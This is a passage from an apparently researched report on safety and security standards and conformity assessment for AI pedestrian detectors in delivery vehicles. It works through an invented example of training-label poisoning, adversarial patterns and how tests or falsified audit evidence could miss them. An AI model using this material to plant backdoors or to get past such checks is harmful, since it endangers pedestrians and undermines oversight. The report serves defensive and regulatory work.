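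Both laboratories could agree and still be measuring something irrelevant, so other specialists who had not seen the test patterns would then try to make the complete shuttles hit dummies on a closed track. If the detectors with the best laboratory scores also led to the fewest collisions, the results would strongly support putting a numerical limit in a standard for such vehicles. Repeating the trial a year later with new attacks would show how long the limit remained useful.

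The same trial could test the assurance-case approach. Before the shuttles went on the track, independent reviewers would read each vehicle's assurance case and predict which attacks would succeed. If their predictions were clearly better than those based on the laboratory scores, regulators would have good reason to require a vehicle-specific argument as well as a test. If their predictions were no better, a short standard with a few well-chosen tests would be cheaper and probably just as safe.

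## Can security be handled apart from safety?

A trial with printed patterns and crash dummies would need people who can design attacks and people who understand how vehicles injure pedestrians. These specialists have traditionally worked under different standards and regulations, and the new European AI standards largely keep that separation. Adelard's engineers, however, have argued since at least 2013 that a vehicle's safety cannot be judged without considering attacks.

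The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, leaves conventional cybersecurity and the wider risk process to other standards, although its introduction notes that attacks on AI can harm people's safety and health. ETSI's EN 304 223 focuses on organisations and their assets. Its definition of risk assessment refers to threats to "the security or functionality of an AI system" and does not mention people.

In security-informed safety, engineers first ask how a vehicle could injure someone, then look for possible causes, including deliberate attacks as well as fog or worn brakes.

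These positions are largely compatible. CEN and CENELEC expect providers to use several standards together, and supporters of security-informed safety still rely on security specialists. The positions differ mainly on where to combine the safety and security analyses and who decides whether the remaining risk to a pedestrian is acceptable.

### Reasons for keeping them apart

Much of security has nothing to do with injury. A delivery company has to protect its customers' addresses and the commercial value of its software, and a safety engineer has little to contribute to either. A separate security standard can cover these matters without fitting them into an analysis of collisions. Much safety work can likewise be done apart from security, since most of what makes a brake reliable is irrelevant to an attacker.

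Security work also requires different skills from safety work. Someone who calculates stopping distances does not need to know how to reconstruct training images from a model. The main British guidance on security-informed safety, the British Standards Institution's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018), acknowledges that staff who oversee safety may not be competent in security.

Security threats change faster than most mechanical hazards. A conventional safety analysis assumes that engineers understand what can go wrong and that the hazards stay fairly stable. A new attack tool can make a security analysis out of date in a day by letting a novice do what previously took an expert. If a company had to reopen the whole safety case each time this happened, it might take months to approve an urgent patch.

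Safety and security specialists treat information differently. Safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that other operators can respond, for instance by grounding an aircraft. Security specialists tend to withhold a vulnerability until they have a solution. Keeping every hazard, weakness and defence in a single file would be convenient for developers, but the file would also be extremely useful to an attacker.

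These are good reasons for separate teams, documents and access rights, but much weaker reasons for letting the security team alone decide whether a risk to pedestrians is acceptable.

### Reasons for joining them

According to BSI, attacks typically change the likelihood of known hazards rather than create new ones, and they can make plausible some hazards that engineers had dismissed as incredible. Every vehicle maker already lists hitting a pedestrian as a hazard. If the safety team estimates its likelihood from accidents alone, while the security team rates attacks without knowing how the vehicle brakes, neither team knows the full risk.

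Combinations of failures are the most troublesome, because an attacker can trigger two normally independent failures at once. BSI gives the example of a car that accelerates by itself while its brakes fail. It explains how this combination affects the automotive safety integrity level, an ISO 26262 rating based on a hazard's severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver can control it. An attacker could also use the car's entertainment system to distract the driver, making a hazard harder to control than the safety team assumed.

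Protective measures can also work against each other. A door that stays locked when its electronics fail keeps intruders out but may trap people in a fire. In another of BSI's examples, a car automatically calls the emergency services after a crash. A low threshold for making the call helps the occupants but could let an attacker flood the emergency services with false calls. Blocking suspicious callers would reduce that danger but increase the chance of rejecting a real emergency call. Choosing the best threshold therefore requires both the safety team and the security team.

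Bloomfield and colleagues note in their TIGARS work that the "air gap", a supposed lack of any connection between a safety system and the outside world, is often a myth. Attackers may also enter through a component with no safety function and then move to other parts of the system. A safety team that looks only at brakes and steering would miss this route.

### What PAS 11281 recommends

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues, 2018) describes two codes of practice that Adelard wrote on security-informed safety, one for railways and one for connected vehicles. The steering group for the vehicle code, PAS 11281, included McLaren, the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and the NCSC. The NCSC's later guidelines for AI were the starting point for ETSI's standard, so it contributed to both the vehicle code and the AI standard.

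BSI words its recommendations with "should", but a company that claims to comply must be able to justify any departure from them. The recommendations cover the whole life of a vehicle and apply to suppliers, repair shops, roadside equipment and digital services. They include protecting the development environment from anyone who might manipulate the design process. That environment could reasonably include the tools for labelling training images.

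The most important recommendation for a vehicle maker is probably clause 3.3.11, under which any safety case should contain evidence that the organisation has managed security risks adequately. An engineer therefore can't just assume there will be no attacks and leave security to another department. The company should also document its assumptions about who might attack and how capable they are, since the claim that a risk is tolerable may depend on those assumptions.

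ETSI's baseline lets operators weigh controls against their corporate risk tolerance. PAS 11281 also expects companies to state their appetite for risk, but notes that whether a risk is tolerable often depends on who benefits from the activity and who bears the risk. This does not set a numerical limit, but it gives a reviewer grounds to reject a decision based only on the company's costs.

When safety and security conflict, BSI compares the level of safety risk with the level of threat. When both levels are low, one policy can usually meet both safety and security needs. When the threat is high, security may require restrictions, and the safety analysis has to show that these are acceptable. In a safety emergency, the company may need to relax security, provided it controls the threats in some other way. For example, if a delivery vehicle's battery catches fire, firefighters may need to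 open a compartment that is normally locked. When both levels are high, the designers may need to include a manual override. In its code, BSI forbids weakening safety requirements for the sake of security but acknowledges that making one system safer can endanger people elsewhere.

A company does not need a single department for both security and safety. If it has separate teams, BSI recommends that they cooperate, for instance through a joint design review. The revised edition of BSI's code, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), is free to download and brings the code into line with newer British standards for automated vehicles. In a note to its scope, BSI explains that security management usually identifies threats, vulnerabilities and possible mitigations, while safety management assesses the consequences and manages the safety risk. Each may also discover things the other needs to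 know.

This division would suit the CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 quite well, because its method also produces threats and vulnerabilities for a wider process. But the draft has its own step for accepting cybersecurity risks. If a company completes that step before the safety engineers have seen the results, it may accept a risk after considering only financial loss. A short clause requiring joint approval of any risk that could injure someone would prevent this without merging the two documents.

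The 2026 scope also includes computer vision that reads road signs, which BSI treats as communication with the outside world. A sticker on a sign can therefore count as an attack on a vehicle's inputs even if nobody has broken into its network. Many vehicle security rules handle this case poorly. Detecting pedestrians is less obviously "communication", so it would be sensible for the scope to mention other uses of cameras explicitly.

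Manufacturers can use PAS 11281 together with ISO/SAE 21434. According to Stroud (2026) in *PAS 11281*, ISO/SAE 21434 provides a general framework for managing several kinds of damage, whereas PAS 11281 considers only safety but gives more specific advice on controls. Stroud also quotes a proposed guide to interpreting UN Regulation 155 that mentions PAS 11281 as a way to consider safety and security together. A manufacturer could therefore use PAS 11281 to support an approval, though the regulation doesn't require it.

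### Adding attackers to the golf cart's hazard analysis

Bloomfield and colleagues tried out part of this approach on the TIGARS golf cart. They describe a risk assessment in seven steps:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the decisions the assessment has to support.
2. Collect existing safety analyses and decide which kinds of attacker to consider.
3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies.
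4. Go through the architecture for hazards, their causes and existing protections.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.
7. Review the defences, the uncertainties and the assumptions about attackers.

The team carried out only the fourth step on the golf cart. It used a hazard and operability study (Hazops), in which a group applies guidewords, such as "no action", to each connection in a system and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The security-informed version adds malicious acts to the possible causes and security specialists to the group.

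"No action" on the camera connection meant that no image arrived. The team recorded two causes, hardware failure and tampering with the lens, either of which could make the cart stop unnecessarily. Existing protections included a comparison with the laser scanner, and the team recommended adding diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for poor image quality. These diagnostics would help whether the camera had broken or somebody had taped over it.

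Bloomfield and colleagues counted an unnecessary stop as a hazard because the cart might stop in the middle of a junction. An attacker could trigger the emergency brake there. Someone who falsified the data used to set the cart's speed could also drive it into an obstacle that the laser scanner had already detected. A security team might treat stopping as the safe response to any attack, unless it worked with a safety engineer, who would know when stopping is dangerous.

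The team assumed a capable attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle. This was reasonable because anyone could buy a production model, take it apart and practise on it. However, the cart was a research vehicle whose developers had considered security only in a preliminary way. The exercise showed that a joint review can produce useful design changes. The note includes no comparison with two separate reviews, so it is unclear how many of these changes a security team and a safety team would have found independently.

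Bloomfield and colleagues also warned that industry would find PAS 11281 challenging. Many decisions rest on expert judgement, and they thought the industry needed more people trained in this kind of analysis. If a company couldn't apply the whole code to an early prototype, they recommended using a partial version and reviewing the hazard analysis whenever a safety component changed or new threat information appeared. This is more realistic than expecting a complete security case while the vehicle's makers are still deciding what it should do.

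### Joint analyses of learned models

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434. Both analyses start from the same description of a camera-based perception system and consider five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing demands, opacity, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

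Because safety and security share a starting point, the connections between them are easy to see. A network that reacts too slowly is a safety hazard because the car may brake late. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by using flickering lights to overload the network. An unfamiliar object may confuse the detector whether it fell off a lorry or somebody put it there on purpose.

Pavlitska and colleagues rate both data poisoning and a deceptive sticker on another vehicle as high risks. They consider data poisoning highly feasible because injecting manipulated images is easy, and the sticker less feasible because the attacker has to get close. These ratings are the team's own judgements, illustrated on a generic system. The team did not attack a real car or test whether other analysts would choose the same ratings.

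The two analyses still end in separate tables, and data poisoning appears only in the threat table. The corresponding row in the hazard table lists crafted inputs but not corrupted training. Pavlitska and colleagues also exclude the training pipeline from the assets they consider, because the weaknesses of neural networks do not affect it directly, but an attacker who wants to alter the labels would target that pipeline. A joint method makes such omissions easier to notice, but someone still has to compare the tables.

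The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, although they are also relevant to ISO 21448, which covers hazards in a system that works as designed. The review suggests using universal adversarial examples, patterns that fool a model on many different images, to simulate bad weather and sensor failures in tests. This could reveal weak points with little effort. But attack patterns differ from real weather, so a detector that withstands them would still need ordinary weather tests.

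*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) tries to quantify the connection between safety and security with copulas, mathematical functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. Suppose that 1% of journeys involve a safety failure and 1% involve a successful attack. Both would occur on one journey in 10,000 if they were independent, but on one in 100 if they always occurred together. The paper reports simulations of the method with five forms of dependence. Applying it to a real fleet would be much harder, because attack frequencies can change as soon as someone publishes a new technique.

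### A thousand altered labels

In an invented example, a company trains the pedestrian detector of a small delivery vehicle on 200,000 images. Somebody relabels 1,000 of them so that crouching people count as background. The company then tests the detector on 10,000 people, 200 of them crouching, and allows it to miss at most 1.2% overall.

| People in the test set | Number | Missed with correct labels | Missed with altered labels |
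|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 200 | 2 (1%) | 12 (6%) |
| All others | 9,800 | 98 (1%) | 98 (1%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 110 (1.1%) |

The detector is six times as likely to miss a crouching person, but it passes, and would do so even if it missed 11% of them. Comparing its total misses with an earlier version's would not help much either, because a difference of ten could easily be chance. But the 12 misses among the 200 crouching people are strong evidence of a change, because the probability of at least that many would be about one in a million if the true rate were still 1%.

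Bloomfield and colleagues found a related problem when they retrained groups of neural networks. Average results improved, but the new versions made some mistakes the old ones had not. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, who worked on a driverless train, likewise warn in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence. They recommend dividing a broad concern into conditions specific enough for a test to provide meaningful evidence. Here that would mean a separate limit for crouching people.

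The total also depends on where the vehicle drives. If its route passes a playground where 20% of the people are crouching, the same detector will miss 2% of all the people there. A security team may have no reason to know this about the route, but a safety analysis depends on such facts.

### Which approach would find the fault?

The table applies four approaches to the example, among them AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method.

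| Approach | What it requires here | Would it reveal the fault? | Would it help trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Check the data, document public sources, test before release | Possibly, if the checks include labels | Yes, mainly through version records |
| prEN 18282 | Measures against data poisoning, a poisoning test, documentation | Only if the tests separate groups of people | Probably |
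| AMLAS | Justify the data and verify the detector on independent data | Very likely, if the requirements mention posture | Partly |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analyse and treat the threat to the training data | Not directly | Yes, by narrowing down the routes |

ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks on data when an organisation designs a model, and again when it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It does not specify the checks, and some could miss an attack that altered about one image label in 200. A program that looks for damaged files would not detect the altered labels. People who inspected 500 randomly chosen images would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but on average they would find only two or three, which they might mistake for accidental errors.

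Provision 5.2.5-1 requires testing as part of a security assessment. A developer could satisfy it by trying to break into the vehicle's software, without counting the pedestrians its detector misses. If the developer included the detector's results, the 1.1% total would look reassuring.

prEN 18282 deals with poisoning much more directly, with measures in clause 10.1 and "poisoning resistance testing" in clause 11.4. The second heading suggests an experiment in which developers train copies of the detector on deliberately corrupted data. Such an experiment could reveal that 1,000 false labels are enough to make crouching people much harder to detect. It would not reveal that somebody had already altered the company's own labels. For that, the developers would have to test the actual detector and look at crouching people separately.

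AMLAS is the most likely of the four to reveal the fault. At the data stage the developers have to justify the labels, and at the verification stage they test on data that other people collected. This independence is essential because if the attacker had also altered the test labels, the company would count a missed crouching person as a correct result.

The test also needs enough crouching people. In a set of 1,000 people with the same proportions, only 20 would be crouching, and the faulty detector would have a 29% chance of missing none of them. More importantly, someone has to think of including crouching people before the test. A safety engineer might do so because children play near the ground. An attacker who knew the test plan would choose a group that the engineer had left out, so the verification team needs to know what the security team is worried about.

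The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 would not reveal the fault, because it does not measure the detector's performance. It could prevent the attack if the analysts list the training labels as an asset. If they rate the harm as severe and the attack's feasibility as high, the standard's example formula gives a risk of 5, the maximum. The company might then limit who can edit labels and require a second person to approve large changes.

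The feasibility rating is debatable. Pavlitska and colleagues consider poisoning easy, but BSI quotes a scale that puts the ability to influence insiders for a specific attack at the fourth of five capability levels, typical of a well-organised criminal group. They could both be right, because uploading pictures to an open collection takes little effort, while bribing a contractor's employee takes money and contacts.

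### Tracing the fault and reusing the evidence

If the verification team finds the 12 misses, the records of public training data that ETSI requires in provision 5.2.4-2 would help trace false labels that an attacker planted in a public collection. The records would not cover images that the company's own vehicles recorded, and a record of an image's source would not identify someone who changed the label afterwards.

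Provision 5.2.1-2, which requires version control for AI assets, is more useful here. If the company compares the current labels with last month's, it will find 1,000 changes that all remove a crouching person. If the labels were wrong from the start, there will be no correct version to compare them with, and the company will need to know who labelled each image. The threat analysis helps because it should already list the people and systems that could have made the changes. An investigator should be able to find out from the documentation under clause 12 of prEN 18282 which protection was supposed to stop the attack.

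The cause may be innocent. Perhaps the contractor told its staff to skip small figures to save time, and they applied this to anyone near the ground. The pedestrian is in the same danger, but the fault is no longer an attack, so it falls outside both ISO/SAE 21434 and prEN 18282. The best argument for a joint analysis is that a company usually has to deal with the fault before it knows who or what caused it. If the security team closes the case because it found no intruder, the vehicle may keep failing to detect people. If the safety team corrects the labels without telling anyone, the company may never investigate an employee who took a bribe and also worked on the cyclist data.

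A shared hazard record could list both causes, as the golf cart team did for the camera. The safety engineers would decide whether the vehicles can keep driving, and the security specialists would investigate what else the attacker might have accessed. The two groups would not need to share every detail of the investigation.

Much of the evidence can serve more than one purpose. The version history that ETSI's baseline requires could support the AMLAS claim that the labels are accurate, and the list of assets could be a starting point for the threat analysis. The AMLAS verification results for crouching people could go into the security test report, provided they come from the same version of the detector. The poisoning experiment could show the threat analysts how many labels an attacker would have to change.

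Results about random mistakes are much less useful as evidence about attacks. If crouching people appear in 2% of the 200,000 training images, the attacker has altered 1,000 of the 4,000 images that show them. The same number of mistakes scattered at random would affect only about 20 of those images. A test showing that the detector tolerates 0.5% random labelling errors could therefore be sound and still provide almost no evidence about this attack.

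## Who checks, and how often

The false labels in the delivery vehicle's training data would be found only if somebody tested the finished detector on crouching people. The maker, an independent laboratory or a public authority could run this test, either once, before the vehicle goes on sale, or again after every update. Since a maker can replace a detector overnight, the timing of the checks matters as much as the tester's independence.

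### The maker, an outside body or an authority

A maker has the model, the training data and the logs, so it can test a new version on the day it is built. It also has a delivery date to meet and loses money if the version fails.

An outside assessor has less reason than the maker to want a system to pass, although the maker usually pays the assessor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the companies they assess. The EU's main safeguard is accreditation, in which a public, non-profit body in each country checks whether assessors are competent and impartial.

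An authority can keep a product off the market, as approval authorities do under UN Regulation 155, but it needs staff who understand how attacks on learned models work.

Outside checks also differ in what they cover. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from JTC 21, relates AI standards to five kinds of assessment. For the hospital shuttle, they might work as follows:

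| Kind of assessment | What it could examine |
|---|---|
| Management system certification | How the company decides when to retrain the detector |
| Inspection | Whether a particular shuttle has the sensors and software it should have |
| Testing | How often the detector misses people in a set of scenes |
| Validation and verification | Whether evidence supports a claim the company has made |
| Product certification | Whether the shuttle type meets a standard, based on tests and documents |

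An assessor accredited for one kind of assessment may be unqualified for another. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation for certifying management systems does not in itself show that a body can judge a technical system, and inspection bodies are not competent to assess quality management systems. A hospital told that an outside body has checked its shuttle should therefore ask what that body examined.

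### The AI Act's routes

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, who assesses a system depends mainly on why it counts as high-risk. The table leaves out special rules for biometric systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities use.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Later checks on the company by the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider chose a notified body |
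| Biometrics, with standards missing or applied in part | A notified body | Yes |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as education and employment | The provider | No |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own law specifies | Depends on that law |
| AI in products under Section B, such as road vehicles and now machinery | Outside the Act's procedures | Depends on the sector's law |

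A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI of the Act. It checks its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the product after sale, and no outsider has to review the result. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It then continues to audit the provider and can run further tests on the AI system.

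Harmonised standards affect who checks biometric systems. A provider needs a notified body until the relevant standards are available, but may do the assessment itself once it can apply them in full. A vague standard would be particularly harmful here, because it could remove the outside assessor without giving the provider a clear test to apply instead.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after a smaller update. The provider therefore has to judge whether a change is substantial, usually before anyone outside has seen the new version.

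### What borrowed procedures can miss

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures in the laws listed in Section A to the products they cover. Most of these laws use the same set of procedures, called modules, which the EU designed for products in general. Under one common combination of modules, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that the units it makes match the specimen.

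This suits a product whose design stays fixed, but is less suitable for a detector retrained every month, because nobody outside the company examines how it decides that a new version is good enough. Jacobs and colleagues argue that assessing a system that keeps learning, or whose reasoning nobody can follow, requires examining the organisation behind it and monitoring the system in use. Annex VII largely provides for both. Only two Section A laws, those on lifts and cableways, offer the module most like it.

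Their more serious criticism concerns which systems count as high-risk. An AI safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act and set their categories without accounting for any danger AI might add. Recital 64 of the Act acknowledges that sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, but the classification rule still relies on those laws.

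Custom-made medical devices are the clearest example. Most can avoid third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implantable. AI in such a device is therefore not classified as high-risk and is exempt from the requirements that come with that classification. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

Factory trucks could have a similar problem. The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety functions based on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A pedestrian detector that does not change between updates might not fit that description. If it does not, and no other category applies, the truck's AI may not count as high-risk, and the AI requirements due by August 2028 might not cover it. The Commission could prevent this by stating that "self-evolving" includes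 models that only the maker retrains.

The best reply to these criticisms is that one assessment by people who know the product is better than two by people who each know half of it. A lift inspector already knows how lifts can cause deaths, and a second assessor without that knowledge would add cost. The Commission wanted to avoid duplicate assessments before it drafted the Act. Sector laws can also be updated to address AI, as the Machinery Regulation partly has been. The provider of a high-risk system must also run a quality management system and monitor its product after sale, even if no outsider audits either.

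This reply is fairly persuasive for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. It does not help with a custom-made device outside that category, which is still subject to medical device law but not to the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees the kind of assessors who would gain work from stricter rules, although they write that their views are not necessarily its own. Their medical device example is convincing regardless of who employs them.

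The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have made audits of the quality management system compulsory for Section A products, but it would also have removed the Act's own requirement to examine the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues, who analysed the proposal and not the final law, warned that some providers could then pass with only an audit of their organisation. A shuttle maker with excellent procedures can still have a poor detector, so an assessor should examine both the procedures and the detector.

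### The missing test method for ETSI's baseline

Nobody has to assess a product against EN 304 223, but a company that claims to follow it will eventually have a customer who asks for proof. ETSI plans to explain how to provide that proof in TS 104 216, which the introduction to EN 304 223 describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems.

TS 104 216 does not appear to have been published. A January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, described it as still in development. ETSI did not mention it in its May overview of the standard and its companion documents, and it was not among the four documents on the ETSI committee's page in July. ETSI has not announced whether it will contain pass-or-fail tests. For now, each company must devise its own method, so two companies that both claim conformity may have checked very different things.

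ETSI has written a similar pair of documents before, for consumer devices such as baby monitors, smart speakers and connected fridges. EN 303 645 contains the baseline requirements, and TS 103 701 describes how to test a device against them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains the procedure. The supplier gives a test laboratory two documents, one stating how the device conforms and one with the extra technical information the testers need. The laboratory works through test scenarios and can accept existing certificates as part of the evidence.

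Under TS 103 701, the laboratory may be an independent testing authority, an organisation that uses the device, or a department of the supplier. The specification requires the laboratory to work competently but does not set detailed criteria for competence or independence. A test report from the supplier's department can therefore follow the same method as one from an outside laboratory, so a buyer has to check who wrote the report.

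Germany's Federal Office for Information Security considers results under TS 103 701 comparable between devices. Testing under the specification can help a manufacturer obtain the office's IT security label, which opened to applicants in December 2021, at first for broadband routers and email services. The Future of Privacy Forum gives no figures on how many devices laboratories have tested, how many failed, or whether those that passed suffered fewer attacks.

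The method will be harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can check whether two baby monitors leave the factory with the same password, and a second laboratory should get the same answer. But the result of a test for resistance to adversarial attacks depends on which attacks the laboratory tries and for how long.

TS 104 216 could still make results comparable by specifying how long testers have, what access they get to the model and what they must report. It has less room to require an outside laboratory, because EN 304 223 only recommends independent testers. If ETSI follows the precedent for consumer products, a manufacturer will probably be able to test its own shuttle.

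### Levels of assurance instead of a pass

In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a framework in which an evaluation leads to a level of confidence, from basic to high, rather than a pass or a fail. They adapted it from their earlier work on ordinary IT systems and software-controlled machines.

The evaluation begins with a profile of the system's purpose, data flows, security objectives, legal and ethical requirements, and risks. The evaluators then choose which parts to examine, which for the shuttle could be the detector, the image-labelling tools and the update server. They collect evidence by checking requirements, modelling threats, testing security and auditing the company, and convert it into metrics. The resulting level reflects how well the system meets its objectives and how much risk remains. The evaluators repeat parts of this work as the system and the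 threats change.

This could suit a buyer who wants more detail than a certificate gives. A hospital might accept a basic level for a vehicle that moves laundry at night but require a high level for a shuttle that drives among patients.

Shukla and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the framework's metrics or combine them into a level, so two evaluators could give the same shuttle different levels. The lowest level, "basic assurance", also needs a better name. They assign it when significant risks remain unaddressed, but many buyers would take the phrase to mean the system is adequate for ordinary use.

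Shukla and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and state that "its real-world applicability remains to be validated". They plan trials with companies and case studies in areas including autonomous systems. For now, the framework is a reasonable checklist of what an evaluation should cover, but there is no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

Common Criteria evaluation, a more established scheme, may also become available for AI. Under this scheme, laboratories assess the security of IT products against an international standard. ISO has registered a project to write notes on applying that standard to AI, but the project is at an early stage.

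### From a legal duty to an automatic measurement

All these methods still require someone to decide when to repeat the check. A different ETSI committee, which specialises in testing, has written a method for checking continuously, TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026). It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. When ETSI (2026) announced the method on 27 January, it argued that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining. The AI Act does not require this method, but the committee expects future harmonised standards to require something similar.

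A company starts by collecting all the requirements that apply to its system into one document. If they conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and the company's own policies.

The company then makes these requirements measurable. It identifies the relevant qualities, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias, and lists the risks to each. For each risk it intends to reduce, it writes a specific requirement and chooses a metric with a unit. It must justify any threshold based on how and where the system will operate. It also specifies how and how often to take the measurement, and how long to keep the result. Software can read the finished specification and run the checks from it.

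ETSI illustrates this with an assistant that drafts replies to customers. The requirement, derived from data protection law and the AI Act, is that its answers and logs contain no readable personal data. The metric is the share of answers and log entries in which a scanner finds such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scanner runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. In the sample report, it finds personal data in 0.3% of cases, and the system receives the status "conformant".

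However, the requirement was *no* personal data, and the scanner found some. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is a good reason to tolerate some findings, but the report should then state how many were real. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "conformant" may believe that the assistant never leaks personal data.

### How the checks run, and what starts them

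The automatic checks use evidence that the system produces anyway. This includes training data, code, settings and test results during development, and logs, the model version in use, error rates, security records and incident reports during operation. Software compares the measurements with the thresholds, links each failure to the requirement it affects and updates the system's status. The company reviews the report, fixes what went wrong and uses the next round of measurements to check whether the fix worked.

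Planned events such as scheduled reviews and system updates trigger a new round of checks, as does every deployment of a new model. Unplanned events such as a large change in the incoming data, a drop in performance or signs of a security problem also trigger one. If the company significantly changes the system, its data or the applicable requirements, the people who approved the measuring method must also review that method again.

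In ETSI's other example, a model forecasts sales for an online shop. After three days of unusual data, its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has about a week to retrain it. The example does not require the shop to stop using the forecasts in the meantime. The shop can tolerate some unsold stock as a result, but a vehicle needs a rule for what happens to it when its status changes.

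### An update to 400 vehicles

Suppose a company operates 400 delivery vehicles and retrains their pedestrian detector to recognise people with umbrellas. ETSI has no vehicle example, but the same kinds of entry would work:

| Item in the specification | Entry for the fleet |
|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | EN 304 223 and the contract with the customer |
| Qualities | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
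| Risk | Retraining makes the detector worse at recognising some people |
| Requirement | Every listed group of pedestrians stays within its own limit |
| Metric | Crouching people missed, at most 2% |
| Measurement | Run the new version on 1,000 stored scenes with a crouching person |
| Frequency | Before release, at deployment and every week |

The new version misses 31 crouching people, or 3.1%, so it fails. ETSI asks companies to consider measurement uncertainty, but chance is an unlikely explanation here, because a detector with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would miss 31 or more only about 1% of the time. The developers can see from the report which requirement failed and look for the cause, which might be false labels in the new images.

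The "before release" entry is essential because TS 104 008 requires a check whenever a company deploys a new model, but does not expressly require the company to wait for the result before installing the model everywhere. If the check ran only at deployment, 400 vehicles might already be driving with the worse detector before the result is known. The company could instead test the update on stored scenes, then install it on ten vehicles, and update the rest only if both stages went well.

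Suppose a corrected detector passes and the company sends it out, but twenty vehicles are in workshops without a connection and keep the old version. The company could identify these vehicles from its records of which model each vehicle is running, and it should report a separate status for each version. Otherwise, the fleet could appear to conform while some vehicles still had a known weakness.

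Once the vehicles are on the road, the most important figure is how often the detector misses a person, which is hard to collect because the detector does not record its misses. The company can count how often the laser scanner found an obstacle that the camera missed, and have people review those scenes. If it uses another AI model for the review, TS 104 008 requires the company to consider that model's errors too.

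The company could also monitor whether the vehicles' surroundings still resemble the training data. ETSI's sales example uses the population stability index for this. In its usual form, the index is

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of category i in the training data and pᵢ is its share now. If scenes at night rise from 20% to 40%, with all other scenes falling to match, the index is 0.196. This is just below the threshold of 0.20 in ETSI's example, so twice as much night driving would not raise an alarm. A vehicle company would need a lower threshold, or a separate one for darkness.

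The index is even less useful against an attacker. If a printed pattern that hides its wearer goes from appearing in one scene in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the index is only 0.002. A researcher's announcement of a new attack would not change the vehicles' data. The company should therefore add such announcements to its triggers, even though ETSI's examples do not include them.

### Control over the measurements

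TS 104 008 makes the company under assessment responsible for defining the scope, choosing the metrics and running the equipment that collects the evidence, whether the final decision lies with the company, an outside assessor or a certification body. In a self-assessment, the company also judges the results and announces its own status. An outside assessor has to verify or accept the company's choices "where applicable", which could mean a thorough review or only a signature.

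TS 104 008 also allows a company to accept a risk instead of reducing it, and an accepted risk is no longer part of the assessment. If the fleet's managers accepted the risk of hitting someone crouching near a vehicle because they thought this rarely happened, the software could report full conformity every week without measuring that risk. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks before looking at any results. If the list includes risks to pedestrians, someone outside the company should approve it.

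For certification, ETSI foresees a "living certificate". The certification body's software would read the company's evidence through a secure connection and could renew or withdraw the certificate automatically. A company could lose its certificate the same day it released a bad update, rather than after the next annual audit. But the evidence still comes from the company, which is liable for its integrity. An intruder or employee who altered the results before they left the company's servers might keep the certificate valid while the vehicles became less safe.

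The method would also be hard for a small manufacturer to apply, because it would need monitoring infrastructure, expertise in both AI and auditing, and a named person responsible for each system's risks. Components bought from suppliers add to the work. TS 104 008 lets a vehicle maker's software automatically query the status of a purchased detector, but only if the supplier runs a compatible assessment.

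Automation may eventually make it cheaper to repeat tests. According to a flyer from the ETSI testing committee, one of its priorities is to use AI to write test specifications, manage test data and report results. But a model that writes tests for another model may miss the same situations, so people should still choose some of the tests.

For a vehicle, the most sensible arrangement is probably for the maker to run automatic checks on every update while an outside body controls part of the test. The outside body could keep several hundred scenes secret and run each new detector on them overnight, which would prevent the maker from tuning the detector to those scenes. Skilled attackers cost too much to hire for every release, but they could try to deceive the complete vehicle once a year and after any major change. The outside body could then add their successful attacks to the secret scenes.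 An authority would need to step in only when a detector failed and the maker kept its vehicles on the road.

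## Several standards for one system, and the time they take

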